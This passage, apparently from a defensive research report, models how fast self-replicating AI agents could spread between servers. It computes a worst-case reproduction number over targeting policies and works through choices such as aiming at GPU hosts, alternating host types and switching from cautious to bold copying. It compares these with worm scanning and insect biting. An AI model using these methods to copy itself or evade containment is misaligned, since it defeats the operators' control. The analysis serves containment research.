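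Merging host types that the agent can tell apart is a serious mistake. Suppose that an analyst has no record of which servers have GPUs and merges B and C into one type, "unhardened servers", which makes up 30% of all hosts. Blind attempts on this type succeed 12% of the time, and the resulting copies make 5.2 attempts each on average, so its within-type reproduction number is 0.63. R for blind spread is still 0.328. The merged model therefore fits data from blind spread as well as the full model does, and those data would not expose the error. But the merged model gives a reproduction number of 0.63 for an agent that targets only the best type, when the true figure is 2.4.

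Leaving out a rare type makes even the blind estimate of R too low. Turner and colleagues give the example of a midge that is about a tenth as common as its main rival in much of South Africa, but about ten times as likely to pick up the bluetongue virus from an infected animal. An analyst who judged the midge's importance by its abundance alone might omit it.

Hosts that cannot pass on an infection need no row or column in the matrix. The European West Nile model leaves out humans and other mammals for this reason, but still counts the bites that mosquitoes waste on them. Unusable computers can likewise be left out, but attempts on them should still be counted. If we added enough unusable machines to the invented population to make up half of it, and copies could not recognise them, half of all attempts would be wasted on them and the blind R would fall to 0.164.

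An analyst can also split hosts into too many types. If ten types all have a true success rate of 10% and agents make 20 attempts on each, there is about a 76% chance that at least one type will show a rate of 20% or more by luck. An analyst who assumed that agents would favour that type would overestimate R. Choosing the types before looking at their success rates reduces the temptation to split too finely, but small samples remain a problem.

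### Hosts with and without GPUs

The copies in Guan and colleagues' network had different roles. All could attack further machines, but those on the 28 hosts without GPUs depended by design on copies on GPU hosts for the model's output.

The value of s for a GPU host therefore depends on what counts as a success. Guan and colleagues found that agents that already had full control of a GPU host installed an ordinary copy in 93.8% of attempts, compared with 69% for a copy with its own working model. Counting ordinary copies would overstate how often spreading added a new source of computing power.

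The number of attempts, m, is harder to define. A copy on a weaker machine can make no attempts unless a GPU host is available to answer its requests. If one is available, m depends on how many other copies share it. Each GPU in the experiment handled roughly three or six requests at once, depending on the hardware. For weaker hosts, m therefore changes with the mix of copies, which a fixed matrix cannot represent.

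One remedy is to count a copy on a GPU host and the weaker machines it supports as a single unit, much as Crawley and Tanaka count a controller and its subagents as one. The weaker machines then raise m for the GPU type instead of forming their own type. If the model's output comes from outside the network, as it did in the main runs, hosts without GPUs can keep their own row and column.

### Why measured rates can mislead

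In Guan and colleagues' study, success rates ranged from 1 in 54 attempts on the hardest host to 15 in 15 on the easiest. Pooling all 996 attempts gives 34%, while averaging the hosts' individual rates gives about 45%. Repeated failures on difficult hosts pull the pooled rate down, so the average across hosts is closer to what s should measure.

Neither figure can be used as s for real servers, because the researchers gave every host at least one weakness and no active defences. If only one server in 20 had such a weakness, and nothing else changed, 45% would fall to about 2%, the value for hardened servers in the invented population. The average was about 56% for GPU hosts and 43% for the rest, but this comparison is unreliable because the researchers decided which weaknesses to put on which machines. No defenders were removing copies, so the number of attempts per copy depended on how long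 the experiment ran and how many targets were left.

Measured values of p apply only to the policy in use when they were measured. If a change to the harness raised the share of attempts on GPU servers in the invented population from 2% to a third, R would rise from 0.328 to 1. The estimates of s and m would still be usable, but the matrix would have to be recalculated with the new values of p.

Records of which copy produced which let an analyst count offspring directly, but the average over a finished outbreak doesn't show how many copies each early copy made. Each copy except the first has one parent, so n copies in any finished outbreak average (n − 1)/n offspring, as with the 0.95 in the 33-host study. If an agent took over all of a 1,000-host network, the average would be 0.999, whether each early copy had made 1.5 others or 15.

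Multiplying averages from the whole run again gives a figure that reflects the closed network. Guan and colleagues' runs averaged about 66 attempts and 21.4 copies, or 3.1 attempts per copy. About 34% of attempts gained full control, and 88% of those led to a new copy. Multiplying 3.1 by these two rates gives 0.93 new copies per copy.

The shape of the family tree is equally uninformative. *Characterizing Internet Worm Infection Structure* (Wang, Chen and Chen, 2010) studies computer worms, which are programs that copy themselves from machine to machine. It assumes that nobody removes infections and that every infected machine is equally likely to cause the next one. In a large outbreak, the chance that a machine infects k others is then close to (1/2)^(k+1), so about half of the machines infect none and over 98% infect five or fewer. This holds for worms that pick addresses at random and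 for worms that concentrate on the parts of the internet with the most vulnerable machines. Simulated worms that preferred nearby addresses produced much the same distribution. A finished tree can therefore look the same however well the worm chose its targets.

### What to measure instead

Counting the offspring of early copies, while most hosts are still free, gives a much better estimate of R. *Share-Borne AI Virus* (2026) does this for malicious instructions that pass between AI assistants through shared documents. No model copies itself in this study, but the statistical problem is the same. In simulated groups of 30 assistants, those infected in the first 15 time steps infected 1.32 to 2.12 others on average, depending on the model. Those infected in the next 15 steps infected only 0.41 to 0.94. The early estimates rest on 19 to 30 infections per model, and the highest would fall from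 2.12 to about 1.4 without a single assistant that infected 19 others.

The same study separates the chance that an uninfected assistant reads an infected document (0.18 to 0.55) from the chance that it then adopts the instructions (0.69 to 1.00). Lack of contact therefore limited the spread more than resistance did, which could not be seen from an overall infection rate. Recording the target and result of every copying attempt would let researchers separate p from s in a similar way.

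Experiments also end before some copies have finished spreading. *Share-Borne AI Virus* treats a chain of infections as unfinished rather than failed if it was still active near the end of a run or had infected every assistant. For one model, this applied to 65 of 69 runs. Estimates of m need a similar correction. Suppose 20 copies make 60 attempts, and defenders have removed ten of the copies by the time the experiment stops. Dividing 60 by 20 gives three attempts per copy, which is too low because the other ten copies would have made more. If each attempt carries the same risk of removal, the better estimate is 60 attempts divided by ten removals, or six attempts per copy.

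Rare types need deliberate sampling. Of 1,000 blind attempts in the invented population, about 20 would reach GPU servers. If eight of those succeeded, s could plausibly be between 0.19 and 0.64, and R_i between 1.1 and 3.8, even if m were known exactly. Assigning 200 attempts to each of the three types would take only 600 attempts and narrow the range of R_i for GPU servers to roughly 2.0 to 2.8.

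The records should come from the hosts as well as the agent. Guan and colleagues checked each machine independently because copies could alter their own code and logs. Crawley and Tanaka recommend repeating tests in controlled environments with gradually larger populations of agents, to see whether success rates rise as copies begin to cooperate. If the rates do rise, s has to be estimated separately for each population size.

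## Computing the reproduction number of an agent that chooses its hosts

Once an analyst has estimated s and m, the only unknowns left in the matrix are the shares p, and these are up to the agent. A cautious analyst can assume the worst. The worst-case reproduction number, R*, is the highest reproduction number that any available choice policy can reach:

R* = max over policies of the spectral radius of K

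If R* is below 1, the spread dies out whatever the agent chooses. If it is above 1, at least one policy lets the spread take off, though a real agent may never find that policy or may lack the information to follow it.

### When one type is best for every copy

If the success rate depends only on the target, and the number of attempts depends only on the host a copy already occupies, R* is the largest within-type reproduction number. Both conditions hold in the invented population, where R* is 2.4, more than seven times the reproduction number of 0.328 under blind spread.

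The proof is easier to follow if we count attempts instead of copies. An attempt on a type-j host succeeds with probability s_j, and a success produces a copy that makes m_j attempts. Each attempt on type j therefore leads to s_j m_j, or R_j, further attempts on average. The policy determines which hosts those attempts target, but not how many there are. Under blind spread, for example, an attempt on a GPU server leads to 2.4 others on average, but 1.68 of these go to hardened servers, where each leads to only 0.2 more. Since no attempt leads to more than 2.4 others on average, no policy can make the expected number of attempts grow by more than a factor of 2.4 per generation.

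K equals diag(s) P diag(m), where P is the table of shares p_ij, and diag(s) has the success rates on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere. Multiplying two square matrices in the opposite order leaves the eigenvalues unchanged, so K has the same spectral radius as P diag(m) diag(s), which equals P diag(R_i), the next-generation matrix for attempts. The shares in each column of P add up to 1, so column j of P diag(R_i) adds up to R_j. The spectral radius is at most the largest column total, so R cannot exceed the largest R_j.

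An agent reaches this limit by aiming every attempt at the best type. In the invented population, a copy then makes on average 4 new copies if it is on a hardened server, 2 if it is on an ordinary server, and 2.4 if it is on a GPU server. Every new copy is on a GPU server, so only the last figure matters in the long run. If the number of new copies follows a Poisson distribution, a first copy on a GPU server starts lasting spread about 88% of the time, compared with never under blind spread.

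An agent can easily pick the wrong type if it considers only the number of attempts or only the success rate. An agent that prefers the hosts where copies make the most attempts would choose hardened servers, with ten attempts per copy, and its R would be 0.2, lower than for blind spread. Choosing the type with the highest success rate works in this population but not in general. If we added a fourth type with a success rate of 0.6, where copies last for only one attempt, an agent that considered only success rates would choose it and have an R of 0.6 instead of 2.4.

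Defenders can lower R* by making some policies unavailable, but the agent's next-best policy may still be dangerous. Suppose they isolate the GPU servers from one another, so that a copy on one can reach only other types of host. The agent can then alternate between GPU servers and ordinary servers. A copy on a GPU server makes 0.6 copies on ordinary servers, and each of those makes 2 copies on GPU servers. The number of copies is multiplied by 1.2 every two generations, so R* is √1.2, or about 1.10, and the outbreak can keep growing.

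### When the best target depends on the current host

The short calculation fails when the success rate depends on both the host a copy occupies and the host it targets. Another invented example has low-compute hosts (L) and GPU hosts (G). The table shows how many new copies one copy makes if it targets only one type of host.

| | From one copy on L | From one copy on G |
|---|---|---|
| New copies if it aims only at L | 0.9 | 1.8 |
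| New copies if it aims only at G | 0.8 | 0.9 |

An agent on a GPU host produces twice as many copies by targeting low-compute hosts as by targeting other GPU hosts. An agent on a low-compute host produces only about an eighth more copies by making the same choice. The two ratios would be equal if the success rate depended only on the target.

An agent that maximises its immediate number of copies always aims at L, because a copy on L makes 0.9 copies there and 0.8 on G, while a copy on G makes 1.8 on L and 0.9 on G. After one generation, every new copy is on a low-compute host and makes 0.9 more, so R is 0.9 and the spread dies out. If copies instead divide their attempts evenly, every entry in the table halves, and the two-by-two formula gives R = 0.45 + √(0.9 × 0.4) = 1.05. If copies always aim at the other type of host, they multiply by 0.8 × 1.8 = 1.44 every two generations, so R = √1.44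 = 1.2.

The table below follows 100 copies that start on low-compute hosts and counts the new copies in each generation.

| Generation | Most immediate copies | Even split | Planned alternation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| 1 | 90 | 85 | 80 |
| 2 | 81 | 92 | 144 |
| 3 | 73 | 96 | 115 |
| 4 | 66 | 101 | 207 |

After one generation the policies are in exactly the wrong order.

If the two types are equally common, the even split is the same as blind spread. The short-sighted agent, with an R of 0.9, therefore does worse than an agent that makes no choice at all. This doesn't depend on the types being equally common. If a share x of hosts is of type L, the R of blind spread is

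R = ½ [0.9 + √(0.81 + 2.52x(1 − x))]

which is above 0.9 for any mixture of the two types and above 1 if GPU hosts make up between about 20% and 80% of the total. Choice raises R only if it serves long-run growth.

Under the same formula, the highest R an agent can reach depends on whether a copy can take its current host into account. If the harness divides attempts between L and G in the same proportions wherever a copy is running, R can reach at most 1.05, at an even split. To reach 1.2, the agent needs a different rule for each type of host, although one rule for all hosts was enough in the simple case.

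### Finding the best policy

With two types and one target type per copy, there are only four policies, and the other three all give 0.9. But ten types would allow ten billion policies, so an analyst with a detailed model needs a faster method than checking each one.

There is an efficient way to find the policy that gives K the largest spectral radius, because copies on each type of host can choose their targets independently. Each type has a list of possible columns of K, and a policy takes one column from each list, in any combination. Cvetković and Protasov (2018), in *The greedy strategy for optimizing the Perron eigenvalue*, call a set of matrices with this structure a product family. (They build their matrices from rows, which correspond to the columns here.) Finding the largest spectral radius in a general set of matrices can be very hard, partly because a search can stop at a matrix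 that is better than similar ones but not the best overall. An agent whose harness applies one rule everywhere doesn't fit the product family structure, because its choice for one type fixes its choice for the others.

Rothblum and Whittle (1982), in *Growth Optimality for Branching Markov Decision Chains*, prove that changing policy from one generation to the next cannot give an agent faster long-run growth than the best fixed policy. In any finite product family, using some single matrix in every generation gives long-run growth at least as fast as any sequence of different ones. A fixed rule for each host type is therefore enough to reach R*, and the search can leave out policies that change between generations.

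To find that rule, we need to know how much a copy on each type of host is worth. Biologists call this quantity reproductive value. In a next-generation matrix, it is the left eigenvector, the set of values w that satisfies

Σ_i w_i k_ij = R w_j

for every type j. The left side is the total value of the new copies that one copy on type j makes. The ordinary eigenvector describes where copies end up, while the left eigenvector describes how much each copy contributes to later generations. In the first two-type example, a copy on type 1 has 1.5 times the value of a copy on type 2.

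McNamara, Houston and Collins, in *Optimality Models in Behavioural Biology*, describe reproductive value as a common measure for comparing actions with different kinds of harms and benefits. In one of their examples, a vole should leave cover to fetch food if the food raises its expected number of future offspring by more than the risk of being killed by a predator lowers it. Schaffer (1974), in *Selection for Optimal Life Histories*, reaches a similar conclusion about ageing, which is that the best life history maximises the sum of present and expected future offspring at each age.

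The difficulty, as McNamara and colleagues explain, is that nobody can identify the best action now without knowing how the animal will behave later. In the L and G example, the value of a GPU host depends on what copies there will do next, and what they should do depends on the value of the hosts they could reach. Policy improvement gets around this circularity by going back and forth between the two:

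1. Start with any policy and write down its matrix K.
2. Compute R and the reproductive value of each host type under that policy.
3. For each host type, score every option by adding up the values of the new copies it would produce.
4. Switch each type to its highest-scoring option, but keep the current option if it ties for the highest score.
5. Repeat from step 2 until no type switches.

Akian, Gaubert and colleagues (2019), in *The operator approach to entropy games*, give a short proof that this process works if, under every policy, each type can eventually lead to every other. Whenever any type switches, the new policy gives every type at least R times its old value and some type more, so the spectral radius rises. Since the number of policies is finite, the process must stop, and it stops at R*. The paper also covers games in which an opponent chooses some of the options to hold growth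 down, as a defender would.

The method can start from the short-sighted policy, in which every copy aims at L and R is 0.9. Under this policy, a copy on G makes twice as many copies as one on L, so L gets a value of 1 and G a value of 2. A copy on L scores 0.9 × 1 = 0.9 by aiming at L and 0.8 × 2 = 1.6 by aiming at G, so it switches to G. A copy on G scores 1.8 either way (1.8 × 1 by aiming at L, 0.9 × 2 by aiming at G), so it keeps aiming at L. The resulting policy is planned alternation, with an R of 1.2.

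In the second round, a copy on G is worth 1.5 times as much as one on L. A copy on L scores 0.9 by aiming at L and 1.2 by aiming at G. A copy on G scores 1.8 by aiming at L and 1.35 by aiming at G. Neither type switches targets, so R* is 1.2.

The method needs the rule about ties here. If the copies on G had switched in the first round, every copy would have aimed at G, which again gives an R of 0.9. Copies on L would then face a tie, and switching would lead back to the policy in which every copy aims at L. The method would alternate forever between two policies under which the copies die out, and would never find the one under which they grow in number.

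The final values also show that no policy can do better. A copy on L has value 1 and produces new copies with a total value of at most 1.2, while a copy on G has value 1.5 and produces new copies with a total value of at most 1.8. The total value of the population therefore grows by at most 20% per generation, even if copies change their policy every time or divide their attempts. Sladký uses the same argument in *Growth Rates and Average Optimality in Risk-Sensitive Markov Decision Chains* to prove that a fixed policy is enough. The proof for the invented population of three types was a special case of this argument. Under the best policy in that population, a copy's reproductive value is proportional to the number of attempts it makes, so counting attempts was equivalent to adding up value.

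An analyst can bound R* before the method finishes. In each round, the analyst divides each type's highest score by its current value, and R* lies between the current R and the largest of these ratios. The first round above puts R* between 0.9 and 1.6, and the second puts both limits at 1.2. If the upper limit falls below 1, the analyst can stop, because no policy can sustain the spread.

Cvetković and Protasov report that with 100 types and 100 options for each, the method finds the best of 10²⁰⁰ possible matrices within a few seconds and rarely takes more than five rounds. With 2,000 types it never took more than ten. An older variant, the spectral simplex method, switches one type at a time and took 200 to 300 rounds on the 100-type problem.

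### Where the method can fail

Policy improvement can give a wrong answer when the matrices contain many zeros. This is a serious problem for host choice, because a policy that aims all attempts at one type leaves only one non-zero entry in each column.

Cvetković and Protasov give an example with three types in which the method stays at a growth factor of 10, although the maximum is 12. Two of the policies it tries have more than one possible set of reproductive values, so the method has to pick one. It uses 2, 2 and 1 first, then 2, 1 and 2, and keeps returning to the same two policies. Reaching 12 requires the option in which type 1 produces 12 copies of its own type, but that option scores 24 each time and another scores 25.

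A common remedy is to add a tiny number to every entry so that no zeros remain, but this can change R drastically. Suppose 50 host types form a chain, and each copy produces one new copy, always in the next type. The spread must end at the last type, so R is 0. Adding 10⁻²⁰ to every entry creates a route from the end of the chain back to the beginning and raises R to about 0.4.

Cvetković and Protasov instead keep the matrices unchanged and use the tiny number only to choose between possible sets of reproductive values. They take the limit of the altered matrix's values as the added number shrinks to zero. An analyst can find these values by starting with a value of 1 for every type and repeatedly replacing each type's value with the total value of the copies it makes. If the results alternate instead of settling, as they do under planned alternation, the analyst averages them over one full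 cycle. In the example with three types, this gives values in the proportions 1.5, 1 and 1. The missing option now scores 18 against 15 for its rival, so the method selects it and reaches 12. Cvetković and Protasov prove that with this change the method can no longer cycle through the same choices.

If some types have a value of zero when the method stops, the analyst has to split the problem into smaller ones. These zeros occur when copies on some hosts can never reach others. R* may then overstate the danger from a particular starting point. If copies on hardened and ordinary servers in the invented population could not reach a GPU server, R* for the whole population would still be 2.4, but spread that began outside the GPU servers would have a reproduction number of at most 0.5. Sladký shows how to divide the types into groups, each with its own maximum growth rate.

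The best policy may not be a fixed one in the exceptional case where no host type can ever lead back to itself, directly or through others. Every policy then has an R of 0, and the spread ends after a few generations. An agent could still try to make as many copies as possible before then, and according to *Multiplicative Markov Decision Chains*, the best policies for this usually change over time. This matters little for containment, because the spread ends whichever policy the agent uses.

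### Why blind mixing usually lowers growth

Trying a wider range of hosts usually hinders spread, although the even split beat the short-sighted policy in the L and G example.

Suppose that each copy in the invented population makes some of its attempts blindly and aims the rest at machines of the type it runs on. As long as at least one copy is on a GPU server, R is 2.4 when no attempts are blind. It falls to 2.16 when 10% are blind, 1.23 when half are, and 0.328 when all are, dropping below 1 at about 60%. An agent therefore doesn't have to compare hosts to have an R above 1 here. Its copies only need to make about 40% of their attempts on machines like their own, which might happen because similar machines tend to be on the same network.

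Samuel Karlin, a mathematician, proved in 1982 that this holds in general. He was studying genetic variants that do well in some habitats and badly in others, and found that a variant could die out if too many of its carriers moved between habitats. Altenberg (2011), in *Resolvent Positive Linear Operators Exhibit the Reduction Phenomenon*, states the theorem in terms of the matrix

[(1 − α)I + αP]D

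D has the growth factor of each place on its diagonal, I represents staying put, and P describes how movement is distributed among places. If movement can eventually lead from any place to any other, the spectral radius falls as α rises, unless all the growth factors are equal. When the growth factors are the within-type reproduction numbers, this matrix is the matrix for attempts in the simple case.

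Altenberg points out that if a gene controls how much its carriers move, selection favors versions that reduce movement. Something similar could happen among AI agents if copies inherited slightly different settings. In a population like the invented one, copies that stayed with their own type would gradually outnumber those that wandered, and average growth would rise without any agent planning it.

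The theorem does not cover the L and G example. If a share α of each copy's attempts goes to the other type, R is 0.9 + 0.3α, which rises steadily from 0.9 to 1.2 as α increases from 0 to 1. *Karlin Theory On Growth and Mixing Extended to Linear Differential Equations* (2010) explains that the theorem covers systems in which growth alternates with a separate phase of movement. In the L and G example, the two are inseparable because the number of new copies depends on which crossing a copy makes. An analyst can check whether growth and movement are separable by using the figures for full effort. If they are, then for any two types, the product of the two within-type figures equals the product of the two crossing figures. Here the products are 0.81 and 1.44, so growth and movement are not separable.

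The theorem also does not apply when blind attempts replace something other than staying put, as *On the Ordering of Spectral Radius Product r(A) r(AD) Versus r(A^2 D)* (2013) notes. Blind attempts can then raise R if the agent has been choosing its hosts badly. For example, if every copy in the invented population aimed only at hardened servers, R would be 0.2, and making the attempts blind would raise it to 0.328.

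The short-sighted rule in the L and G example is a bad choice of this kind, although it would do no harm in the invented population of three types. McNamara and colleagues describe the same weakness in animals, which tend to follow simple rules that work well in their usual surroundings. Many birds prefer to incubate the largest egg, which is probably a good rule in the wild, but in experiments they try to sit on objects far too large to be eggs. A targeting rule may likewise make an agent spread slowly in one network and quickly in another, so a low R in a test network does not guarantee a low R elsewhere.

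### Surviving or growing fastest

R* describes the fastest long-run growth, but an agent may care more about whether its copies survive at all. The two goals can require different policies, because survival depends on the whole distribution of the number of new copies, while R depends only on the average.

Suppose that all hosts are alike and each copy can choose between two hypothetical options. The steady option produces no new copies 10% of the time, one copy 60% of the time and two copies 30% of the time, for an average of 1.2. The bold option produces no new copies 90% of the time and 15 copies 10% of the time, for an average of 1.5, so it has the higher R. But if a single copy and all its descendants choose the bold option, the chance of lasting spread is only about 6%, compared with about 67% if they all choose the steady option.

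To find the best policy for survival, let q be the chance that spread from one copy eventually dies out. It dies out only if the spread from every new copy does, so an outcome with two new copies contributes q², and one with 15 contributes q¹⁵. A copy that wants to survive takes the option with the smaller total:

q = min(0.1 + 0.6q + 0.3q², 0.9 + 0.1q¹⁵)

The smallest solution is q = 1/3, using the steady option. With several host types, each type has its own equation of this kind. Etessami, Stewart and Yannakakis (2012), in *Polynomial Time Algorithms for Branching Markov Decision Processes*, show how to solve these systems efficiently to any desired accuracy. They also note that some fixed choice for each type always minimises the chance of dying out, even if the controller could randomise or use the whole history.

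The same policy sometimes gives both the fastest growth and the best chance of survival. In the L and G example, planned alternation does this if the numbers of new copies follow a Poisson distribution. The chance of survival is then about 26% for a first copy on L and 37% for a first copy on G.

To both survive and grow fast, an agent may do best by changing its policy as it spreads. In the example with steady and bold options, copies could use the steady option until there were 100 of them and the bold option after that. The risk of early extinction would be about the same as with the steady option alone, because 100 copies that all follow the bold option have only about a 0.2% chance of dying out. The population would then grow by a factor of 1.5 per generation instead of 1.2. An estimate of R from the early spread would be too low for the later spread, even though the hosts and the agent's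 abilities had not changed. Copies would need to know roughly how many others there were, but agents that researchers have already tested can easily share this kind of information.

For defenders, R* is still the right test of whether containment is secure. If R* is below 1, the population's expected total value shrinks every generation under any policy, so the agent cannot survive, whether it is cautious or bold.

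An agent might have a third goal, which is to reach a particular type of host at least once. Etessami, Stewart and Yannakakis (2015), in *Greatest Fixed Points of Probabilistic Min/Max Polynomial Equations*, show that there may be no best policy for this goal. Suppose that in each generation a copy can either try to multiply, with a two-thirds chance of leaving two copies and a one-third chance of leaving none, or stop multiplying and take a 1% chance of reaching the target. Starting from a single copy, the agent has a better chance if it multiplies first and tries for the target once there are many copies. The chance of success approaches 50% as the agent waits for a larger population, but never reaches it, so for every policy there is a better one with a longer wait.

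## Comparing the calculation with worms and insects that choose their hosts

Nobody has measured how much faster an AI agent spreads when it chooses its hosts, but researchers have studied uneven targeting in Internet worms and biting insects. Some worms followed rules that favoured certain addresses, and mosquitoes and midges bite some animals more than others. The worm research used real data on where machines were, and it supports the claim that choice can multiply R. The insect research is more mixed, because some preferences raise R and others lower it. Part of the effect in insects also depends on a feature of biting that copying between computers lacks.

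### Worms that target crowded networks

The Code Red worm of 2001 could infect about 360,000 machines among 4.3 billion possible addresses, so only about one random attempt in 12,000 could succeed. But vulnerable machines tend to be concentrated in certain networks, because administrators often run the same software across a whole network. Chen and Ji, in *An Information-Theoretic View of Network-Aware Malware Attacks*, calculated how much a worm gains by aiming more attempts at those networks.

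They measure speed by the infection rate, which is the average number of machines that one infected machine infects per unit of time while most targets are still free. Their model has no defenders, so infected machines never stop infecting others. If defenders removed infected machines, R would be the infection rate multiplied by the average time to removal. A rule that made the infection rate ten times as high would then make R ten times as high, as long as the average time to removal stayed the same.

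To measure clustering, Chen and Ji divide the address space into n blocks of equal size. If f_i is the share of all vulnerable machines that are in block i, the non-uniformity factor is

β = n(f₁² + f₂² + … + f_n²)

β is 1 if every block has the same number of vulnerable machines, and n if one block has them all. Under proportional weighting, each block receives a share of attempts equal to its share of vulnerable machines, and the infection rate is β times the rate for random targeting. The formula squares the shares because a crowded block receives more attempts and each of those attempts is also more likely to succeed.

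Full concentration, in which every attempt goes to the most crowded block, raises the infection rate further. It multiplies the random rate by n times the largest share. If four blocks hold 70%, 10%, 10% and 10% of the vulnerable machines, proportional weighting multiplies the random rate by 2.08 and full concentration multiplies it by 2.8. If blocks are treated as host types, this matches the simple case of the R* calculation, where the best policy also aims every attempt at one type.

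Chen and Ji calculated β for ten distributions from five data sets, which included attack logs, a list of web servers and the victims of a worm called Witty. β ranged from 7.8 to 48.2 with 256 blocks and from 31.2 to 416.3 with 65,536 smaller blocks. The table gives results for 448,894 addresses that had sent unwanted traffic to monitors at the University of Wisconsin. These results use the smaller blocks and an assumed rate of 100 attempts per machine per unit of time.

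| Targeting rule | Infection rate | Multiple of random rate |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.0105 | 1 |
| 75% of attempts in the machine's own block, the rest random | 0.4118 | 39 |
| Proportional weighting | 0.5456 | 52 |
| Full concentration | 2.8152 | 269 |

Simulations gave rates within a few per cent of these. That confirms the algebra but doesn't test the assumptions, because the simulated worms obeyed the same ones as the formulas. The locations are those of real addresses that send unwanted traffic, which are only a stand-in for vulnerable machines. A fully concentrated worm also could not keep up its rate for long, because the most crowded block held only about 0.4% of the vulnerable machines, or roughly 1,800.

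In the invented population of hardened, ordinary and GPU servers, whether an agent weights its attempts or concentrates them can determine whether R exceeds 1. An agent that aims every attempt at GPU servers has an R of 2.4. If it divides its attempts in proportion to the three success rates (0.02, 0.10 and 0.40), about 77% go to GPU servers and R is 1.95. If it divides them in proportion to where blind copies have succeeded, only 16% go to GPU servers, because there are so few of them, and R is 0.72. An agent that repeats the pattern of its past successes may therefore gain much less than one that compares success rates. The two proportional rules give the same result for Chen and Ji's blocks because the blocks are all the same size.

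Early speed-ups overstate the gain over a whole outbreak. Chen and Ji considered a worm with Code Red's speed and number of targets, with vulnerable machines distributed so that β was 153. They found that infecting 99% of those machines took 10 hours with random targeting and half an hour with proportional weighting, a 20-fold speed-up. If the worm had kept its early 153-fold advantage throughout, it would have finished in about four minutes. The advantage shrinks because proportional weighting sends few attempts to sparse networks, so the last machines take a long time to reach.

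In *Optimal worm-scanning method using vulnerable-host distributions*, Chen and Ji compared more rules for a worm like Witty, with 12,000 vulnerable machines and ten infected at the start.

| Targeting rule | Minutes to infect 90% |
|---|---|
| Random over all addresses | 46.3 |
| Random over addresses that Internet traffic can reach | 13.3 |
| Proportional weighting, 256 blocks | 6.6 |
| Always the block with the most uninfected machines, 256 blocks | 4.2 |
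| Proportional weighting, 65,536 blocks | 1.6 |

Much of the gain came from skipping unreachable addresses. Traffic can reach only 28.6% of addresses, and leaving out the rest cut the time by more than two thirds, even with no preference among the remaining networks. Comparisons with a worm that tries every address therefore overstate what an agent would gain if it could already see which machines exist.

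Better information also helped more than a better rule. The best rule for 256 blocks took 4.2 minutes, while the cruder proportional rule took only 1.6 minutes when it had figures for smaller blocks. (For defenders, the same paper concludes that the best arrangement is to spread an application evenly across the address space.)

### When preferring nearby machines backfires

A worm can benefit from clustering without a map of vulnerable machines. Code Red II and Nimda, two worms of 2001, made most of their attempts on addresses close to that of the infected machine. If a share a of attempts stays within the machine's own block and the rest are random, the infection rate is

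1 − a + aβ

times the random rate, provided that infected machines are distributed in the same way as vulnerable ones. Among Witty's victims, 80% were in just 2.4% of the 65,536 blocks, and β was 126.7. Keeping 75% of attempts local would have made such a worm about 95 times as fast.

Chen, Chen and Ji prove in *Understanding Localized-Scanning Worms* that local scanning slows a worm down when vulnerable machines are evenly spread. With β = 1, the formula above gives a factor of 1 for any share of local attempts, so it misses this slowdown, which develops as the worm spreads. If all blocks start with equally many vulnerable machines, the blocks with the most infected machines have the fewest left to infect, so more and more local attempts reach machines that already have the worm. Local attempts do better than random ones if the blocks with more infected machines also have more left to infect.

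*On the performance of Internet worm scanning strategies* (Zou, Towsley and Gong, 2006) also finds that local preference makes a worm spread faster when vulnerable machines are unevenly distributed, and that cooperation between infected machines in finding targets helps little. For AI agents, a shared list of hosts already tried may therefore matter less than shared knowledge of which hosts are worth trying.

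Local preference makes the result depend more on where the outbreak starts. In Chen and Ji's simulations on the Wisconsin data, the variance in infection rate between runs was almost four times as large as under proportional weighting. A worm that started in a crowded network spread rapidly.

There is less evidence from real outbreaks. Chen and colleagues cite a finding that Nimda and Code Red II accounted for 90% of infection attempts over seven weeks in the autumn of 2001. This fits the theory, but there were no otherwise identical worms without the local preference to compare them with. Zou and colleagues leave congestion and human countermeasures out of most of their models. The Slammer worm of 2003 followed the curve their models predict only at first, then slowed as its traffic congested the Internet.

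### How a biting preference enters the matrix

Insects that carry disease add a step to the matrix, because an infection has to pass from an animal to an insect and back. *Where are the horses?* (Lo Iacono, Robin and colleagues, 2013) models African horse sickness, a viral disease that midges carry between horses. Midges also bite cattle and sheep, which cannot catch it.

The matrix has one type for horses and one for midges. Both diagonal entries are zero, since horses and midges hardly ever infect their own kind directly. The other two entries are the number of horses that an infected midge infects and the number of midges that an infected horse infects. R is the square root of their product because infections alternate between horses and midges, as copies did between GPU servers and ordinary servers.

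The midges' preference affects both cross entries through φ, the share of bites that fall on horses. An infected midge needs to bite a horse to pass on the virus, and an uninfected midge needs to bite one to pick it up, so each entry is proportional to φ, and so is R. As with the birds in the West Nile model, φ depends on the numbers of horses and other animals and on the midges' preference between them.

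If the number of midges stays the same, adding cattle always lowers R. With four cattle per horse and midges that have no preference between them, a fifth of bites fall on horses, and R falls by 80%. Ecologists call this a dilution effect.

But more livestock may also mean more midges. If the number of midges grows in proportion to the total number of animals, the model of Lo Iacono and colleagues implies that four cattle per horse multiply R by 0.45 when midges have no preference, by 0.07 when they prefer cattle eightfold, and by 1.49 when they prefer horses eightfold. In the last case, the cattle help sustain extra midges that mostly bite horses. Lo Iacono and colleagues conclude that predicting the effect of livestock requires knowing both the midges' preference and how their numbers respond, and that good measurements of either are scarce.

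Unusable computers also waste an agent's attempts, but they do not increase the number of attempts, so nothing in the agent's case corresponds to the extra midges.

### Why uneven biting can raise R

A mosquito's preference can raise R even if every possible host is equally good at passing on the infection. Christopher Dye and Günther Hasibeder worked on this problem in the 1980s, including in *Population dynamics of mosquito-borne disease* (1988). *Quantifying Leishmania Metacyclic Promastigotes from Individual Sandfly Bites* credits them with the method for calculating the effect. Compared with even biting, R is multiplied by

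1 + CV²

where CV is the coefficient of variation of the biting rate, meaning its standard deviation divided by its mean. (This version counts from one infected person to the next, so it has no square root.)

*The Interaction between Seasonality and Pulsed Interventions against Malaria* derives the same factor from a next-generation matrix that groups people by how often mosquitoes bite them. A person bitten four times as often as average is four times as likely to catch malaria and, once infected, infects four times as many mosquitoes. That person therefore contributes 16 times as much to transmission as an average person.

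According to *Human-to-mosquito transmission efficiency increases as malaria is controlled*, 20% of people may receive up to 80% of the bites in some places. At 80%, those people receive four times the average number of bites, and everyone else receives a quarter of the average. R is then 0.2 × 4² + 0.8 × 0.25² = 3.25 times as high as it would be with even biting.

Field measurements can give even higher factors. *Variation in natural exposure to anopheles mosquitoes* estimates that uneven biting multiplied R by 4.8 at the start of the malaria season in its study area, 4.2 at the peak and 8.4 at the end. Some mosquitoes had fed on several people, and assigning those meals more cautiously lowers the estimates to 3.3, 3.2 and 5.7.

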